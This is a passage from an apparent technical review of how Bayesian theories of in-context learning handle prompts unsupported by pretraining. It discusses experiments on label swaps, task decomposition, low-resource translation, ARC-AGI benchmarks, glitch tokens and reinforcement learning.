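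The extension replaces the infinite score with a finite one. Suppose the rival then starts with an advantage of 10 nats, and each example adds an average of 0.8 nats of evidence for the intended task. After ten examples the rival is typically still ahead by about 7 to 1, but after 20 the intended task leads by about 400 to 1. If the initial advantage were 100 nats, it would take 125 examples to offset it. The error still falls exponentially with the number of examples, because the rival's advantage from the instruction is fixed while the evidence for the intended task keeps growing.

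Tong and colleagues show that any fixed, finite score leads to the same exponential rate, so the rate cannot help identify the right score.

To choose one, they place instructions in the network's embedding space, where each token is a vector, and draw a straight line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. A transformer supplies scores that match the true log-likelihood ratios at supported instructions. With suitable components, these scores are analytic along the line, so their values on any short stretch determine the rest. Choosing the scoring network therefore fixes the score at the unfamiliar instruction.

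However, pretraining supplies only separate points, not a continuous stretch. Tong and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a polynomial that equals zero at every supported instruction and one at the unfamiliar instruction. Adding any multiple of this polynomial to one of an analytic model's output scores leaves its predictions for supported instructions unchanged, but can arbitrarily change its prediction for the unfamiliar one. They accept that the extension comes from the network and the analyst's assumptions, and that the data do not determine it.

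### Why consistent wording matters

If every example uses the same strange label, the label counts as one instruction copied many times, so its penalty applies only once. If every example has a different strange label, each adds its own penalty. Suppose each label favours the rival by 0.5 nats, while each example provides 0.8 nats of evidence for the intended task. The intended task still gains 0.3 nats per example. If each label favours the rival by 1 nat instead, the intended task loses 0.2 nats per example, and after 50 examples the rival is ahead by about 22,000 to 1.

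Occasional typing errors are an intermediate case. If each error carries a penalty of 2 nats and the examples remain equally informative, the intended task eventually becomes the most probable as long as fewer than 40% of the examples contain an error. Tong and colleagues prove that varying labels can lead to the wrong task even when the examples are informative, so no general guarantee is possible without a limit on the labels' average penalty.

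Counting copies once is itself an assumption about pretraining. In a small experiment, Tong and colleagues trained transformers on prompts containing several independently drawn wordings, each copied the same number of times. The networks responded to the number of distinct wordings, and the number of copies had no clear effect. But each distinct wording shifted the log odds by only about 0.0003 nats, while exact Bayes would have shifted them by about 2.6, given the evidence each wording carried.

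In a larger test, Tong and colleagues gave Alibaba's language model Qwen3-235B-A22B between 1 and 50 worked additions, followed by a fixed addition problem with the answer 1345. The example answers were always sums, but the signs differed between versions. One version used a plus sign, another used a multiplication sign throughout, and a third used a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random for each example. The researchers tracked how much the log probability of each correct digit changed as they added examples.

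With plus signs, the probabilities hardly changed. With a consistent multiplication sign, they changed a lot at first and then settled as the model became more confident in the sums. With varying signs, they still jumped irregularly after dozens of examples, and confidence stayed low. A smaller Qwen3 model behaved similarly, with larger changes.

The theory predicts this contrast, but the result is weak evidence for the particular extension. The test had one target answer, and nobody computed a score for any of the symbols. Any learner that looks for regularities in a prompt would probably find consistent symbols easier. Tong and colleagues also note that no one can check whether Qwen's pretraining ever paired these symbols with addition.

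A related reported result does not depend on unfamiliar wording. When Qwen3-235B had to name the sport associated with a country, it was 60% accurate after eight examples of distinctive national sports and 20% accurate after eight ambiguous ones. The number of examples matters less than how well they distinguish the intended task from other possible tasks.

### The gap between the extension and the model

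The exponential guarantee applies to the extended Bayesian predictor. For a real model, Tong and colleagues add another term:

model's error ≤ β e^(−αN) + gap

Here N is the number of examples, α depends on how well they separate the tasks, and β includes the instruction's fixed cost. The gap is an upper bound on the difference between the model's probabilities and those of the extended predictor. The gap itself is at most the error at the familiar instruction plus a term that grows with the distance to the unfamiliar one. The guarantee is useful only if this bound stays small as examples accumulate, and the model's error vanishes only if the bound shrinks to zero. Training on supported prompts doesn't ensure that the bound stays small or that it shrinks to zero.

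Tong and colleagues measured the actual difference in five small transformers trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication with remainders, a setting in which they could compute the extended predictor. The table gives the largest difference in the probability of any answer along the line between the two instructions, averaged over the five networks. Distances are scaled so that 1 is the typical distance between two supported instructions.

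| Distance from the familiar instruction | Difference after 1 example | Difference after 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

At short distances the networks followed the extended predictor fairly well, and the difference between them was somewhat smaller after 64 examples than after one. At distances of 1 or more, the difference was larger after 64 examples than after one. If the extended predictor gives the right answer a probability close to 1 after 64 examples, a difference of 0.46 means the network gives that answer a probability of only about 0.54. A new instruction can therefore be too far from a familiar one for the theory to describe the network well, even if it is no further away than familiar instructions are from each other.

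Another experiment, by Tong and colleagues, suggests why distance from a familiar instruction causes trouble. They gradually changed an instruction's embedding in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from "add" to "subtract". In the middle half of the path, the log probability of the correct sum was more than five times as sensitive to small steps as near the start. The model's behaviour close to a familiar instruction therefore poorly predicts how sharply it will change further away.

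### Choosing steps that training supports

Examples cannot help in the same way when the task itself is unsupported. However, a person or another program can break the task into supported steps, as with the alphabetical rule for cities, although the errors from each step add up. This leaves the prior unchanged, because the model carries out each step with abilities it already learned in pretraining.

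Tong and colleagues tested this with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 16, wrapping around after 16. They trained five networks on three operations: adding 1, doubling and subtracting 3. In that order, the operations turn x into 2x − 1, which was never a single task in training. A second plan produces the same function by adding 2, then doubling and subtracting 2 in one step, then subtracting 3, but its first two steps were not in training.

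| Examples | Error without a plan | Error with supported steps | Error with unsupported steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.456 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.072 | 0.877 |
| 16 | 0.963 | 0.016 | 0.904 |
| 64 | 0.965 | 0.008 | 0.898 |

Without a plan, the networks did about as badly as the Bayesian account suggests. A predictor that weighted the three trained operations equally would have an error of 0.961, because adding 1 and subtracting 3 each agree with 2x − 1 for only one of the 17 inputs and doubling never does. The plan with unsupported steps was as long as the successful plan, so writing out intermediate results was not enough to produce the improvement. After four examples, the errors of the supported steps summed to 0.074, close to the whole sequence's error of 0.072.

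In the language-model version, Tong and colleagues further trained Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on six-digit addition and then gave it seven-digit problems, such as 1,234,561 + 1,323,212. One plan removes the last digits, adds 123,456 and 132,321, multiplies the result by 10, and adds 1 + 2. The model had received 10,000 training examples for each kind of step. Another plan separates out the millions, adds 1,000,000 to 1,000,000 and 234,561 to 323,212, and combines the results. This plan requires adding seven-digit numbers, which the model had not practised.

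The first plan did better than answering directly, and most of its errors came in the final step. The second did worse, and its accuracy fell from step to step. Many people would find the second plan at least as easy, so a step that looks simple to the person writing the plan may still be poorly supported by the model's pretraining.

The simplest form of the additive bound assumes that the model's input at each step contains only the examples and the current result relevant to that step. If all the earlier work stays in the prompt, as it usually does when a chatbot reasons in writing, it can affect later steps, and the bound needs a further correction.

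### Training on many priors

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) changes pretraining itself, unlike the additions discussed so far, which come after pretraining or stand outside it. The aim is for a model to learn to use whichever prior the prompt describes. Each training sequence is built from one randomly drawn prior. It contains 20 small datasets, each from a different task drawn from that prior, followed by a new task from the same prior. The model has to predict the outputs of this last task.

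A simplified example shows how the model should use the earlier datasets. Suppose each task multiplies the input by a slope, and the slopes in a sequence are normally distributed with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first 20 datasets have slopes averaging 4, and the new task has a single example with an input of 1 and an output of 2.5. The prior suggests a slope of 4, the example suggests 2.5, and the example is four times as precise, so the Bayesian estimate is

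(1 × 4 + 4 × 2.5) / 5 = 2.8

A model that ignored the earlier datasets would predict about 2.5, and one that treated all the data as coming from a single task would predict about 4.

In the experiments, the tasks had eight coefficients, and the means of the priors ranged from −8 to 8. In linear regression, the transformer's forecasts for priors in this range almost matched those of an ideal predictor that knew the true prior, and they were worse without the 20 datasets. When the outputs were binary, the datasets helped a lot after five examples of the new task but made little difference after 20 examples, which by then outweighed the prior. When Zhu and colleagues kept the new task fixed and changed only the earlier datasets, the transformer's forecasts stayed much closer to those of a predictor that used the datasets as information about the prior than to those of one that pooled all the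 data.

Here the pretraining data supply the family of priors and the user supplies evidence about which one applies. This supports more tasks, but the family still excludes some priors. If the true mean is 12, an exact Bayesian that allows only means from −8 to 8 will put most of its weight near 8. In the linear experiments, the transformer did better than such a predictor on priors outside the family when it had few examples of the new task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it extrapolates between priors. In any case, it was not following Bayes' rule under the family on which they trained it, so the problem of unsupported tasks recurs for priors outside the family.

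The extrapolation was also limited. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied how often the priors produced extreme coefficients. A transformer trained only on light-tailed priors gave adequate forecasts for moderately heavy-tailed ones, but its forecasts deteriorated for priors with tails so heavy that they have no mean. Training on a wide enough range of tails gave accurate forecasts throughout. An approximate Bayesian calculation with the same family of priors failed in nearly the same cases.

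On real weather data, the extra datasets improved predictions in one test and made them much worse in another. The task was to predict air temperature from place, time and elevation, and the prompt could include two more datasets from the same region at other times. When the training samples came from all of 2019, including these datasets lowered the log loss on data from 2020 from −2.00 to −2.31. (Log loss can be negative for continuous outputs, because a density can exceed 1.) In the second test, Zhu and colleagues trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half. The extra datasets raised the test loss from −0.39 to 7.13 but lowered the loss on the validation data from late June, so a user who relied on the validation score would have chosen the wrong model.

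### Was the extension fixed in advance?

If defenders of the Bayesian account may choose how to extend the prior after seeing the network's output, the account can fit any output. They can add the trained network's own forecasts to the prior as a distribution with negligible weight, and the account will then reproduce the network's answer to every unsupported prompt exactly, without explaining any of those answers. Certain choices in each extension therefore need to be fixed before anyone looks at the completions.

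| Extension | Who or what supplies it | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over computable forecasts | The analyst | The programming language and a way to approximate the sum |
| Prior over networks | The architecture and the starting weights | The distribution of weights, and how closely a network must fit the data |
| Finite score for an instruction | A scoring network chosen by the analyst | The scoring network, the familiar instruction and the path |
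| Decomposition into steps | The user or another system | The plan, with each step tested separately |
| Training on many priors | The pretraining data and the prompt | The family of priors and the datasets in the prompt |

By this standard, the experiments with computable reference predictors are the most informative. Zhu and colleagues chose the family of priors before training, so the transformer could have failed to match the ideal forecasts, and outside that family it sometimes departed from exact Bayes. Tong and colleagues' small transformers could also have followed the extended predictor at every distance, but did so only at short ones. The Qwen3 arithmetic test has no reference predictor, so it can support only the general claim that consistent wording helps.

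The universal prior is the hardest to test, because no one has specified a programming language and derived a forecast for "abaa" from it. The prior over networks is easier to test. An experimenter could sample small networks with random weights, keep those that fit the grammatical strings, and publish the share that continue "abaa" with b. Training networks from fresh seeds would then show whether gradient descent produces that completion equally often. If random sampling almost never finds a network that fits the strings, the experimenter would also have to choose an approximation before this training.

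## Judging unfamiliar prompts given to large language models

The sharpest tests of the Bayesian account all relied on knowing the pretraining distribution. Nobody knows it for a large language model, so nobody can calculate p(c) for a user's prompt or list the tasks in the prior. We can only use indirect evidence to estimate how unfamiliar a prompt is, then check whether the model's answers fit the Bayesian account better than they fit other explanations.

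### Measures of unfamiliarity

The easiest measure to obtain is the model's own perplexity on the prompt, the exponential of its average log loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, collected around a hundred or more wordings of each of several tasks and checked whether models did better with the lower-perplexity ones. When OPT-175B, a 2022 model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic, accuracy tended to be higher for lower-perplexity wordings (a correlation of −0.77). With film reviews, the correct label's log probability tended instead to be higher for higher-perplexity wordings (a correlation of 0.35).

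Perplexity does not reveal whether a prompt is unsupported, because a network's final layer gives every token some probability, so even "abaa" has a finite perplexity. Perplexity also relies on the model's estimate of how likely the text is, which is least reliable for rare text. It averages over the whole prompt, too. For the random string followed by an exact copy, the loss is about 10.8 nats per token in the first half and almost zero in the second. The perplexity is therefore around 220, against 8 for ordinary English at three bits per token, even though exact Bayes assigns the next token a probability near 1. Finally, perplexity depends only on the text, so a list of capitals has the same perplexity as an identical list written to follow the alphabetical rule.

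Another approach is to search for the prompt in the model's training data, if the developers have released it. Gonen and colleagues searched OPT's corpus for their 108 news prompts and found only nine of them word for word. The model's average accuracy over all 108 was 57.5%. Even if it scored 100% with those nine, it would have averaged 53.6% with the other 99, about twice the 25% expected from guessing among the four topics.

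The missing prompts were of a familiar kind, asking what an article is about. Searching for an exact match is even less informative for arithmetic. There are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens has room for fewer than 10¹³ of them. A search for almost any twelve-digit addition would therefore find no match, whether the corpus contained a billion long additions or none. Finding a match can also mislead, since the word "revert" may appear millions of times without ever meaning "reply".

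Researchers can also invent a task after the model's training cutoff. This rules out a memorised copy of the answer, but the model may still have trained on many similar tasks, as with a newly written crossword. The method stops working for later models once the task is public.

### Swapped labels and invented ones

Suppose a prompt labels every favourable film review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". Such text is possible, so the Bayesian forecast depends on how probable the swapped task is relative to the ordinary one. If the ordinary task gives a review its usual label 90% of the time and the swapped task does so 10% of the time, each example multiplies the odds of the swapped task by nine. Even with a prior probability of one in a million, the swapped task would become more probable than the ordinary one after seven examples.

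In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they could not learn swapped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the swapped one.

After eight examples with swapped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the swap on about 52% of film reviews. It may have half adopted the new rule, or its answers may no longer have depended much on the reviews. Tasks with more labels help separate these possibilities. On news topics, the model gave the true label 44% of the time and the swapped label 21% of the time. On a three-label test of logical inference, it gave the swapped label 24% of the time. Both rates for the swapped label are below chance, so the model had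 not learned the new mapping on those tasks.

An exact Bayesian could behave this way if its prior for the swapped task were low enough, especially since the prompts began with an instruction to classify sentiment in the ordinary way. But it should then switch abruptly as examples are added, because two more examples multiply the odds by 81, enough to raise the probability of the swapped task from 10% to 90%. Measuring how behavior changes with the number of examples, separately for each set of examples, would be a better test than an average at eight examples.

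Other models do learn swapped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could do so on tasks such as identifying hate speech, and that attention-based models gained most from extra examples. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which larger models overrode the usual meanings of labels and smaller ones did not. If the models were trained on the same data, an account based only on the pretraining distribution does not predict this difference, because the exact forecast does not depend on a model's size.

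*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Sixteen demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the correct answer on counterfactual images, where the answer favoured by training is wrong, but hardly changed the probabilities for real images. Bayes' rule predicts both results if the demonstrations shift weight from the task "name what is usual" to the task "name what is in the picture", because the two tasks have the same answer on real images. A model that simply learned to rely more on the image would show the same pattern.

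Arbitrary labels are a different test because they have no usual meaning that the model must override. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models descriptions of dogs and cats labelled with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", assigned without any rule. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words in the prompt and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this is inconsistent with Bayesian inference, since nonsense labels match no concept and so should not change the model's usual answer.

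That conclusion depends on leaving an obvious task out of the prior, which is continuing a column of codes whose meaning the reader cannot work out. Many documents contain such columns, and the best forecast for the next entry is another code. Each prompt had eight examples, in which three of the five words appeared twice and two appeared once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next word is new is the share of examples whose word has appeared only once, here 2/8. That leaves 75% for the words already shown, so the models, if anything, gave those words less probability than this simple estimate does.

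When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", two of the three models still gave "dog" a probability of 35% to 41% for descriptions of dogs. So Liu's description of the models as choosing only from the labels shown does not always hold for ordinary labels. Inference can explain this result better than retrieval from a list can, because a list of animals makes another animal plausible.

Other results in the same paper are harder for the Bayesian account to explain. When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was close to zero, as one would expect if the task were to write "cat" every time. A single correct "dog" label rules that task out wherever it appears. Yet in Liu's test, one such label restored accuracy to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. If the examples are independent draws from one task, their order should not matter. A prior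 in which the task can change partway through a document would give more weight to recent examples, but one would have to specify it before looking at the results.

Liu's remaining argument is that no Bayesian posterior computes an answer and then discards it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers contain the right answer, and later layers replace it with the label from the prompt. But the Bayesian account describes a network's outputs, not how it computes them, and a network that averages forecasts from several tasks may well compute one of them and then give it little weight.

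### Patterns over random letters and words

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open language models with sequences of 20,000 letters, written like "F Q V F Q", generated by hidden Markov models. They designed three of the four families of processes for the study, so those three are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. A Bayesian predictor would infer which process was generating the letters and, at each point, the probability of each of its hidden states.

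The models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Learning this slow is compatible with Bayes' rule. If the true process has a prior of one in a trillion, it starts 28 nats behind a common alternative. If it then predicts better by only 0.005 nats per letter, it takes about 5,500 letters to catch up.

A much simpler method, counting what usually follows each short sequence of letters, could have produced forecasts this good. For the typical process in each family, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. A three-letter alphabet has 81 possible four-letter sequences, and each appears about 120 times in 10,000 letters, which is enough to estimate what usually follows it.

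Balcells and colleagues therefore examined the models' activations. A linear regression on them predicted the exact probabilities of the hidden states, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Replacing the part of the activations that the regression used with values for an unrelated state made the models' forecasts much worse. For most of the processes, the activations also contained more information about the hidden state than the next-letter probabilities do, which is some evidence against plain counting. But the researchers had chosen 40 processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so we can't infer from the results how often models succeed on new ones.

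*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test. It places unrelated words on a hidden grid and gives models the sequence of words that a random walk visits. Predicting a possible next word requires little inference, because a model can copy a word that followed the current one earlier. A five-by-five grid has 80 possible moves, so a walk of 1,500 steps shows each about 19 times on average. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling the induction heads, which do this kind of copying, reduced two small models to chance on other artificial sequences.

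In the second part of the test, examples map each word to the one two squares below it. Copying cannot solve this part because those two words are never neighbours in the walk. Open models with up to 27 billion parameters mostly failed, although their activations had come to reflect the grid's layout. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, the Gemini models answered almost perfectly.

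An exact Bayesian with grids in its prior would have little doubt about the layout after such a walk. One without grids might learn only a table of permitted moves, which predicts the next word equally well but gives "two squares below" no meaning. Taken alone, the failure could therefore come from the prior or from the network. The activations suggest that the open models failed because they had trouble using what they had worked out.

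Changing the prompt's format supports the same conclusion. The open models usually continued the walk correctly when it appeared in their own partly written reply. They did much worse when it appeared in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their activations reflected the grid equally well. Those tokens provide no evidence about which words are neighbours, so Bayes' rule does not obviously explain the drop.

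### Translation from a grammar book

Kalamang, a Papuan language, has so little written material that researchers use it to test whether a model can translate a language from a grammar book in the prompt. If Kalamang is missing from pretraining, translating it is an unsupported task. But looking up words in a glossary and imitating sample translations are probably supported, so a Bayesian account predicts that a dictionary and example sentences will help. They would also help a model that simply copied word for word. A grammatical explanation should help too if the pretraining data contains enough text that states a rule and then applies it, as language textbooks do.

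In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different materials, then tested each with the same kinds of material. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Materials in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
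|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 0.346 | 0.384 |
| Dictionary and sentences | 0.332 | 0.382 |
| Dictionary and grammar | 0.273 | 0.293 |
| Sentences and grammar | 0.263 | 0.315 |
| None | 0.170 | 0.197 |

The grammar made little difference, but this was a weak test of whether models can use grammatical rules, because each prompt contained only two passages, which a program had selected by string matching. The score also gives credit for the right words in the wrong order. However, *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) matched excerpts to the grammatical features of each Manchu sentence and found that the excerpts still helped little. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites work that traces the whole benefit of grammar books to their example sentences.

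These results are easier to explain if a model combines familiar skills than if it learns a language from a description. They don't show that the descriptions are outside the support, because applying an abstract rule to a new sentence may take more computation than a small model can manage, even if pretraining contained many examples of doing so.

### Newly made puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of purpose-made puzzles. In the first two generations, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver applies it to another grid. The third consists of small games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, these games test exploring, building a model of the game, working out the goal, and planning.

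The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, and that the benchmark's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. Within months, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The November 2026 scores, some of which are from smaller models, come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
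| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

For the grid puzzles, a Bayesian account predicts success if the hidden rule combines operations already in the prior, such as reflecting a shape or counting objects. Success would also be expected from training on similar puzzles, or from a program that proposes many rules and checks each against the examples, so the scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

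The account applies less to the games because it covers prediction from a given context, and a player also has to choose actions that will reveal useful information. This may partly explain why Inkling 2 Small does so well on the first benchmark and so badly on the third.

Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The model's weights, and therefore its prior, were identical in both tests, so the lower score cannot mean that the games were beyond anything the model had learned.

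### Tokens that training hardly touched

One kind of unfamiliar input can be traced to specific untrained weights. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, before they train the model, and often on different data. Some tokens in its vocabulary may therefore never occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) is named after one such token, " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's tokenizer. The paper's tests did not flag this token as under-trained in GPT-2, but did in GPT-J, which used the same tokenizer with different training data.

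In models with separate input and output embeddings, a token that never appears in the training input receives no gradient on its input vector, which stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps would reduce the vector to 5% of its original size. The vector passed to the rest of the network therefore depends on that starting value and the optimiser's settings. In terms of the prior over networks, the data do not change the distribution of this vector.

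Training determines how often a model should write a token that never occurs in the training data, but not how it should respond when it reads one. At every step, the loss penalises probability on tokens that did not come next, so the network learns never to produce the unused token. Bayes' rule likewise gives such a token a very low probability.

Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens by measuring these vectors, then checked whether the model could repeat the tokens this flagged. In most models, they confirmed that between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. For OLMo, a model with open training data, their measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training, even for common tokens.

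*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines glitch tokens more broadly, counting any token that the model fails to repeat or spell, or whose letters it fails to count. By this definition, 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary are glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 0.4% in Llama 3 8B. Most of these failures probably have little to do with missing training data, because a token can appear often in training without the text stating how many letters it has.

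One repair for glitch tokens replaces each one with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Given "fortawesome" as one token, a model described a game about building forts, and after the replacement it correctly described a library of icons. Across ten models, the method repaired 85% of the glitch tokens.

If a tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, pretraining would never have produced the replacement sequence either. The sequence then has probability zero, but the models usually handle it well, so zero probability does not by itself cause bad output. The sequence is made of familiar tokens with well-trained vectors, and the network's inductive bias carries over to the new combination.

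### How later training changes what is covered

Developers usually train a model further between pretraining and release. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Requests in a chat format may be rare in pretraining, but they are the norm in these later stages. Whether a prompt is unfamiliar to a released model therefore depends on this later training as well as on pretraining.

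Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the ideal result of a common form of reinforcement learning, which penalises departures from a fixed reference model. For a prompt x and an output y with reward r(y), the best new distribution is

new probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in place of the likelihood. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The factor exp(10) is about 22,000, which raises the probability to 0.996. An answer that started at 10⁻⁹ would reach only 0.00002, and one that started at zero would stay there.

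The reference model is usually an instruction-tuned network, so the relevant prior already differs from the pretraining distribution. Practical algorithms only approximate the formula, and the reward directly affects the model's behavior only on prompts used in this stage of training. The earlier problem applies again to other kinds of prompts, with a new distribution in place of p.

The translation experiments show how much the method of further training can matter. Šnajdr and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on several languages, with a dictionary and other materials in each prompt, then tested it on five others, including Wolof and Guarani, which probably appeared in small amounts in the pretraining data. Training on correct translations lowered the average score on these five languages from 0.18 to 0.09. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.27, but the model trained this way scored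 0.12 without the materials. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model better at using a dictionary in the prompt, whatever the language.

Instruction tuning can also make models rely more on the usual meanings of words. *Beyond the Black Box* describes tuned models as giving a label's usual meaning more weight than the mapping in the examples. Liu found that tuned models given plain text still copied the label when all the examples shared one, with accuracy gaps of 52 to 87 percentage points. The proper chat format reduced the gap to 18 points in one Llama model, but Liu could not readily explain a Qwen model's behavior. Changing only the format can therefore turn a prompt that training covered into a rare one.

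Step-by-step reasoning changes a model's context instead of its weights. An exact Bayesian would learn nothing about the task from text it sampled itself. Its posterior might shift as it wrote, but the average over everything it might write would equal the posterior it started with. If reasoning helps a real model, the likely causes are extra computation and the chance to break one unfamiliar problem into several familiar ones. Claude Opus 5 did something like this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where, according to The Decoder, it translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Reasoning does not always help, however. When Lepori and colleagues removed it from two Gemini models, the larger one did worse, but the smaller one sometimes did better.

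### New mathematics and the support

In 2026 AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model helped with several such problems and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Proofs of the open problems could not have been in the training data because nobody had found them yet.

But a new proof can still be a supported string, and writing it can be a supported task. The prompt states a problem in ordinary mathematical language, and requests for proofs are common in textbooks and papers. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, each with a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it. The whole proof then has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is tiny but above zero, so the proof is in the support. A system that could check each step and retry the failures would complete the proof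 in an average of about 222 step attempts.

In such a system, much of the success comes from the checking and from reinforcement learning on other problems, neither of which is part of the pretraining prior. The success also doesn't prove that the task was inside the prior's support, since small transformers have solved tasks that their training distribution excluded. The experimenters could tell that those tasks were excluded only because they had chosen the distribution themselves.
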